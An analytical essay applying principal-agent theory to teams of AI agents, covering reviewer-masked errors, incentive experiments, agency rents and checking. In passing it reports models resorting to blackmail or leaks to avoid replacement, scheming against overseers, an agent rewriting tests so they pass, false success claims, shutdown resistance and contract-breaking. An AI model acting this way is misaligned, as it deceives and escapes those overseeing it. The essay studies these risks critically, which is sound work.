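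Tomašev and colleagues also compared their requirements with existing protocols for AI agents and found large gaps. A2A, which AI agents use to find each other and exchange tasks, doesn't verify that a task marked as completed was done. AP2, a payment protocol, can cap what an AI agent spends but can't withhold payment until someone has checked the work.

### Errors that later corrections hide

Azevedo's June 2026 work on masking helps explain a further weakness of signed reports. Corrections that hide one AI agent's mistakes matter more in a chain, because each stage depends on the corrected work of the stage before it.

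Take five stages that each do their own part correctly two-thirds of the time. A stage's work is right only if its input was right too. After each stage, a reviewer fixes 70% of the errors, including inherited ones. Azevedo's formulas then give these results:

| Stage | Right before review | Right after review | Right with no reviews anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 88.0% | 44.4% |
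| 3 | 58.7% | 87.6% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 58.4% | 87.5% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 87.5% | 13.2% |

A firm that saw only the delivered work would think it had five good AI agents. If it dismissed the reviewers to save money, the final result would be right 13% of the time instead of 87.5%. The firm can be misled this way even if nobody hides anything, because each reviewer, by doing what the firm wants, removes the evidence that an earlier stage made a mistake.

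In the uncorrected results, the second stage looks worse than the first (60% compared with 66.7%), although the two are equally competent, because it inherits errors that the first reviewer missed. To judge the second stage fairly, the firm has to know whether the input it received was right.

If B's code and C's tests both rely on A's database design, one mistake by A can damage both in the same way, and comparing the two won't reveal it. In one of Azevedo's models, the failure of a shared source lowers quality by 29% at the point where the branches that rely on it meet. He recommends correcting early stages before others build on them. The evidence comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so the percentages don't carry over to a real project.

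In the delegation chains that Tomašev and colleagues describe, this affects what B should sign. Their sample report lists a subtask as complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. If B repaired C's work before scoring it, the report may be accurate and still mislead A about C. To prevent this, B would have to report the scores from before and after its repairs, but it has little reason to do so if the first score makes its choice of subagent look bad.

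## Whether AI agents respond to incentives

The claim that B has little reason to report an embarrassing score assumes that B cares how its choices look. Principal-agent theory similarly assumes that delegates want something, can tell what an action will bring them, and act differently when the rewards change. Companies and employees mostly fit that description. Whether a subagent does depends partly on who or what counts as the delegate.

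### Three possible delegates

When the lead agent gives B the invoicing code, the delegate could be the company that sells access to the model, the trained model, or the model working under instructions for this job.

| Possible delegate | What an interest could be | What a payment could be |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Profit | Money |
| The trained model | A lasting tendency to bring about some outcomes and avoid others | Reward during training; perhaps continued use |
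| The model as instructed for one job | The goal in its instructions | Points or money that the instructions mention; more tokens or wider permissions |

Principal-agent theory applies most easily to the company that provides the model. Saig and colleagues pointed out that when customers pay by the token, the company gains from quietly using a cheaper model. Contracts aimed at providers rely on this interest in profit and need no assumption about what a model wants.

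A trained model's interests, if it has any, would be tendencies that persist from one task to the next. During training, developers score the model's outputs, and a program adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers call the score a reward, but while a wage gives an employee a reason to act without changing what she wants, training changes the model's tendencies. The rewards stop when training ends.

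An AI model's goal in a job is whatever its instructions give it, so two copies of the same model can play a buyer and a seller and work against each other until the conversation ends. A lead agent could promise another agent $50 for code that passes its tests, but the other agent has no bank account and nothing to buy.

A company can also turn a contract down, which is why the participation constraint exists. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to models by treating a user's prompt as an implicit offer, which the model implicitly accepts or rejects. On this account, a model rejects the offer when it doesn't produce the output the user wanted. But this doesn't distinguish a model that can't do the job from one that won't, and the theory needs that distinction.

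### Hidden context and rival goals

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that principal-agent theory applies to a team of AI agents if its members have unequal information and conflicting goals, and that teams of AI agents can meet both conditions.

In their argument about information, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and intermediate reasoning, which the lead agent doesn't receive automatically. To know everything, a principal would have to read every tool call, document and step of reasoning. A human doesn't have the time. A language model has more time, but its context window is limited and models tend to lose track of information in long texts. The reasoning that a model writes down also may not be what produced its answer, and neither a human nor another model can interpret its internal calculations.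 Some relevant information therefore stays hidden. This part of the argument is convincing, because a principal that took in everything its subagents saw would have little reason to delegate.

The evidence for conflicting goals comes mostly from tests in which a model learned that its operators planned to replace it, or had a goal that clashed with theirs. Rauba and colleagues quote an Anthropic report as finding that, in at least some cases, models from every developer it tested resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Researchers call the covert pursuit of such goals "scheming". Rauba and colleagues see it as what principal-agent theory would predict when a delegate has conflicting goals and is imperfectly monitored. A model that hides the harm it does is a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well until people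 trust it and give it more freedom is a case of adverse selection, because it conceals what type of model it is.

These tests were simulations, and the principal was usually a person. Rauba and colleagues themselves call the case of one language model scheming against another "forward-looking". The evidence shows that a model can act against its principal under pressure, but not that B's goals normally differ from the lead agent's on a billing project.

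They also defend the assumption that AI agents maximise something. They argue that it fits AI agents better than people because developers train AI agents to optimise an objective. But the training program does the optimising, and the resulting model may pursue something else. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that AI agents are optimisers but still conclude that nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

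Payment is the least developed part of the proposal. Rauba and colleagues concede that the notion of a contract between a person and a model is unclear, and suggest treating a model's public release as the moment of signing. That separates what the model hides beforehand from what it does afterwards, but it gives the model no pay. Their example of pay is a gold miner who finds gold two-thirds of the time if he works hard, which costs him 10, and one-third of the time if he shirks. They set his bonus for finding gold at 100. A miner who doesn't mind risk needs only 30, because the extra one-third chance of the bonus has to be worth 10. A find is worth 2,000 to the employer and a failure 500, so with a bonus of 30 the employer would keep 1,480 on average, not the 1,433 they calculate. The mistake makes bonuses look slightly worse than they are when the miner wants money. Experiments would be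 needed to find out whether B would work harder for a bonus.

### Promising money to a language model

Experimental economists often pay people to do dull tasks and measure how much harder they work when the pay goes up. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five sets of instructions. Some instructions promised $0.50 for every correct answer, some stated that there was no pay, and some also told the model that it was a human participant.

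| Instructions | No pay | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% correct | 68.6% correct |
| "You are a human participant" | 68.6% | 68.6% |

The models got 68.5% right when the instructions mentioned neither pay nor a human role. Under the ordinary instructions, the promise changed accuracy by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. A rough conversion of the regression results suggests the true effect is probably between a loss of one point and a gain of two. Several of the published p-values are above 1, which is impossible, so the estimates and their standard errors are safer to rely on.

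Lack of room for improvement only partly explains the result. The models already got at least 90% right on four tasks, but only 25% on sudokus and 27% on counting tasks.

Belotti and colleagues attribute the result to language models having no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed process. That claim is too strong for reasoning models, which can vary how much they write before answering. The researchers recorded how many tokens the models used but don't report whether the promise of pay changed the number. They also set models with adjustable reasoning effort to high and marked any response over 2,048 tokens as wrong, so extra effort could have lowered accuracy. All five sets of instructions asked the models to be as accurate as possible, so the bonus rewarded something they had already been told to do.

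### Threats, budgets and permissions

Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that an incentive must be something the principal can set and the AI agent can observe. It must also depend on results that somebody has checked, and change what the agent can do or what it gains. A larger token budget or permission to send emails can meet these conditions, but Su argues that a promise in a prompt is not an incentive. If two arrangements leave an agent with the same options, payoffs and information, the agent has no reason to choose differently under one than under the other.

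Su proposes measuring how agents respond to incentives with an "incentive elasticity", the percentage change in return on investment divided by the percentage change in the incentive. He estimated elasticities in a simulation of a personal AI agent that works through thousands of tasks. Raising the agent's bonus by 50% increased the return by only 1.7%, a change he couldn't distinguish from zero. Cutting its average permission level from 3.6 to 1 reduced the return by about 75%, which gives an elasticity of about 1.

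These figures follow from rules that Su programmed into the simulated AI agent, so they aren't evidence about language models. Even in a real test, a high elasticity may show only that a resource is useful, because an AI agent that isn't allowed to edit files will achieve less whether or not it cares about having that permission.

Su also ran an experiment with real models on 60 tasks in scheduling, table analysis, document questions and planning. In one version of the instructions, he told the AI agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The success rate was 90.0% with neutral instructions and 86.7% with the threat, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect because the agent solved nearly all the tasks outside scheduling with either set of instructions. Of the 15 scheduling tasks, it got nine right with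 neutral instructions and eight with the threat.

In a second arrangement, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, had every answer checked and allowed a second attempt. The AI agents then solved all 60 tasks, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows the effect of better resources. It doesn't test incentives as Su defines them, because the AI agents got the resources based on the value of the task, not their past results.

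The figures imply that the AI agents falsely claimed success only once in 240 runs. If that held generally, C's report of forty passed tests would be more believable, but these tasks were short and had an outside check. Su expects false claims to matter more in long projects where AI agents control their own reporting.

Su recognises that resource-based incentives, if they did work, would bring a danger, because an AI agent whose future budget and permissions depend on staying in service would have something to lose from a shutdown. Rewarding an agent with continued operation could therefore encourage the resistance to replacement that worries Rauba and colleagues.

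### Payoffs that define the task

Models respond much more when the payoff determines which action is best. In Malenfant's safety game with a scripted partner, the rewards were only numbers in a text. GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra still started making queries at almost exactly the share of the team's reward where querying became worthwhile. Across nine query costs, they missed that share by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra. Fable 5 mostly ignored the rewards.

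The contrast with Belotti and colleagues may arise because their bonus added a reward to a goal the models already had, while Malenfant's payoffs told the models what the goal was. If so, a stated payoff works as an instruction. The firm in the earlier bonus example had to pay the worker 25 for a success, because a worker offered 15 would have been careless, but it could promise B 25 or 25,000 and pay nothing.

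Earlier experiments also found large differences between models. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson tested models in principal-agent games, including the online shopping task with competing principals. In 2025, Kirshner, Pan and Wu extended this research to contracts under moral hazard, with language models as employers and workers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people do in standard economic games and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. They proposed additional training to give models either rational or moral preferences. If that training works, developers can choose how sensitive a model is to pay, and a firm can't assume that a model it hasn't tested will respond to pay.

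*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had AI agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language and then act under them. The contracts were worth less than those reached by a simple concession-based bargaining rule, and they left out provisions for unforeseen events that ordinary language would have allowed. The agents also broke their contracts when it was convenient, although keeping them would have secured the gains from trade.

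The paper concludes that contracts between AI agents will need real institutional incentives, partly because human principals may otherwise encourage their agents to cheat for profit. Institutional penalties make most sense for the people and companies behind the agents, since they have money to lose. A fine that exists only in an agent's instructions is another stated payoff, and it will work on only some models.

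### Incomplete instructions

B can also fail the firm without wanting anything different. Suppose the lead agent tells B to make all the tests pass, and B rewrites a test that its code can't pass. A human programmer would probably know that the firm didn't want this, even though nobody had forbidden it.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Hadfield and Koh see a close analogy with the rewards developers specify for AI systems, which can't cover every case either. They draw on a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield that connected incomplete contracting with the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If gaps in the instructions cause the failure, principal-agent theory's usual remedy of paying for results can make it worse. For example, a bonus for every passing test gives B, or its provider, another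 reason to rewrite the tests.

Hadfield and Koh's example of an AI agent that shops for a household shows that such gaps can be harmful on a large scale. The household can't describe its preferences among thousands of products, so the agent sometimes buys the wrong thing. In a large market, independent and unbiased mistakes largely cancel out, and prices still reflect what people want. But if the agents share a bias towards one marketplace, their mistakes add up and prices become misleading, even though no agent has an interest of its own.

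To help distinguish the two explanations, the lead agent could tell B not to change the tests and run the job again. If B then repairs its code or reports that it can't, the gap in the instructions was probably the only problem. If B finds another way to make the tests pass without fixing the code, a rival goal becomes more plausible. That goal may still be narrow, such as a habit of satisfying tests that B's model picked up in training because developers rewarded passing them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about paying for the measurable part of a job may therefore apply better to the developer's training than to anything the firm promises B.

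### Behaviour learned from text

Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which language models made choices consistent with maximising expected utility, and others in which the models showed human biases. They point out that models learn from economics textbooks and from accounts of how people behave. In such texts, people who expect a bonus try harder, so a model that improves after a promise of money may be reproducing that pattern. Hadfield and Koh resist concluding that AI agents work like people, partly because there is too little evidence about how the agents behave and the technology is changing fast.

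They also doubt that today's models have stable preferences, and they note that training can have unpredictable effects. In one example, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code. Afterwards, when a user described troubles with their spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. A person who takes a job writing bad code doesn't usually change in that way, so results about human delegates offer little guidance.

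Some of their evidence is now out of date. They report that in a 2025 study, almost all models did barely better than guessing at problems about maximising profit. By July 2026, four of the five models in Malenfant's scripted game made no errors on questions about their payoffs. Malenfant's questions were probably simpler than those in the 2025 study, but poor arithmetic is no longer a good reason to expect models to ignore incentives.

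A firm may not care where an AI agent's response to an incentive comes from, as long as it is reliable. People also learn from others how to react to a bonus, but an employee learns from experience too, and stops working for bonuses that never arrive. A model that starts each job without memory of the last one can't learn this, so an empty promise would have the same effect the hundredth time as the first. To find out whether an AI agent responds to consequences or to words, researchers would have to vary the two separately over many jobs and let the agent remember what happened. Belotti and colleagues varied only the words, and Malenfant's payoffs were only scores.

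### How much a very capable delegate could take

If AI agents develop interests and act on them, principals could lose more as the agents become more capable. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that agency theory gives reason to expect only limited losses from very capable delegates. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) examines his argument, focusing on agency rents, such as the 12.5 that the delegate gained in the bonus example. If AI systems can extract little or no rent, they will have little wealth with which to influence the future.

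According to Carlier and Davidson, the rent depends on the delegate's private information, the nature of the task, the noise in the principal's estimate of the delegate's output, and competition among delegates. More complex tasks tend to bring higher rents. Capability can therefore raise or lower the rent, as a variation on the earlier bonus example shows. A careful job is still worth 90 on average and a careless one 50, but the principal now pays the bonus if the work passes a check, which careful work does 90% of the time.

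| Delegate and task | Cost of care | Careless work passes | Bonus | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| More capable delegate | 2 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 85.5 |
| Work that is harder to judge | 10 | 60% | 33.3 | 20 | 60 |
| Both, and much harder to judge | 2 | 85% | 40 | 34 | 54 |

The second row supports Hanson, because a capable delegate finds careful work easy and the principal can get it for a small bonus. The last row supports the worry, because a capable delegate may take on work that the principal can hardly evaluate. Which row fits AI agents depends on whether methods for checking their work improve as fast as the agents do.

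Rents also don't capture everything the principal loses. If care cost 10 and careless work passed 80% of the time, the bonus would have to be 100, and expected pay would use up the entire 90. The principal would do better to pay nothing and accept careless work. The delegate would then earn no rent, but the principal would have 50, compared with 80 if it could see the delegate's effort.

The loss stays limited in all these cases because the model assumes that the worst the delegate can do is work carelessly and that the principal can always refuse to pay. An AI agent that can delete customer records or send money could do more damage than the job was worth, and withholding a bonus wouldn't undo it. Hanson's conclusion is reasonable for delegates that depend on their principals for pay, under contracts that courts enforce, but it is little guide to a delegate that can take what it wants without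 being paid.

### Delegates without interests

Much of the theory remains useful even if AI agents have no interests. Suppose an AI agent works carefully on 70% of its jobs, whatever anyone promises it. With the success rates from the bonus example, it succeeds 78% of the time. If its provider can't change how often it is careful, a bonus of 25 for each success costs the firm 19.5 per job on average without raising the success rate.

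Unequal information and costly checking remain, because the firm can't see which jobs the AI agent did carefully, and finding out takes work. If the firm checks every job and reruns the careless ones until they are done carefully, the success rate rises from 78% to 90%, which is worth 12 per job. This takes about 1.4 checks per job, so the firm gains if each check costs less than 8.4, ignoring the cost of the reruns.

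The earlier principal could inspect 1% of jobs and pay 1,000 for each one done carefully, because the prospect of a check kept the delegate careful on the other 99%. But if an AI agent doesn't react to that prospect, inspecting 1% of jobs corrects only 1% of the careless ones and adds only 0.12 to the average job.

On the other hand, an AI agent without interests is easier to learn about. Su wants audits to be random because an AI agent that games the system would behave well whenever it could predict a check. An agent without interests has no reason to save its mistakes for unchecked jobs, so even a predictable sample gives a fair picture of the rest of its work. The exception is a model whose developer trained it only on checked work, which may do better on the kind of work that usually gets checked. If it does, the firm has to take the same precautions as with a delegate that cheats.

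Spending limits also remain useful. In the computing-budget example, an AI agent preferred to spend 0.1 more than the right amount, and the best limit was 0.9. The calculation is the same whether the extra 0.1 comes from a provider's interest in higher bills or from a habit the model acquired in training.

Asking the AI agent for advice, however, becomes much more useful. A delegate with interests would have responded to a correction of 0.1 by exaggerating more, so the principal could learn only whether the right amount was above or below 0.3. An AI agent that overestimates by 0.1 out of habit won't react to the correction, so the principal can subtract 0.1 from every estimate and make the decision itself. As long as the remaining errors are typically below about 0.09, the principal does better than it would by letting the AI agent decide within the best limit.
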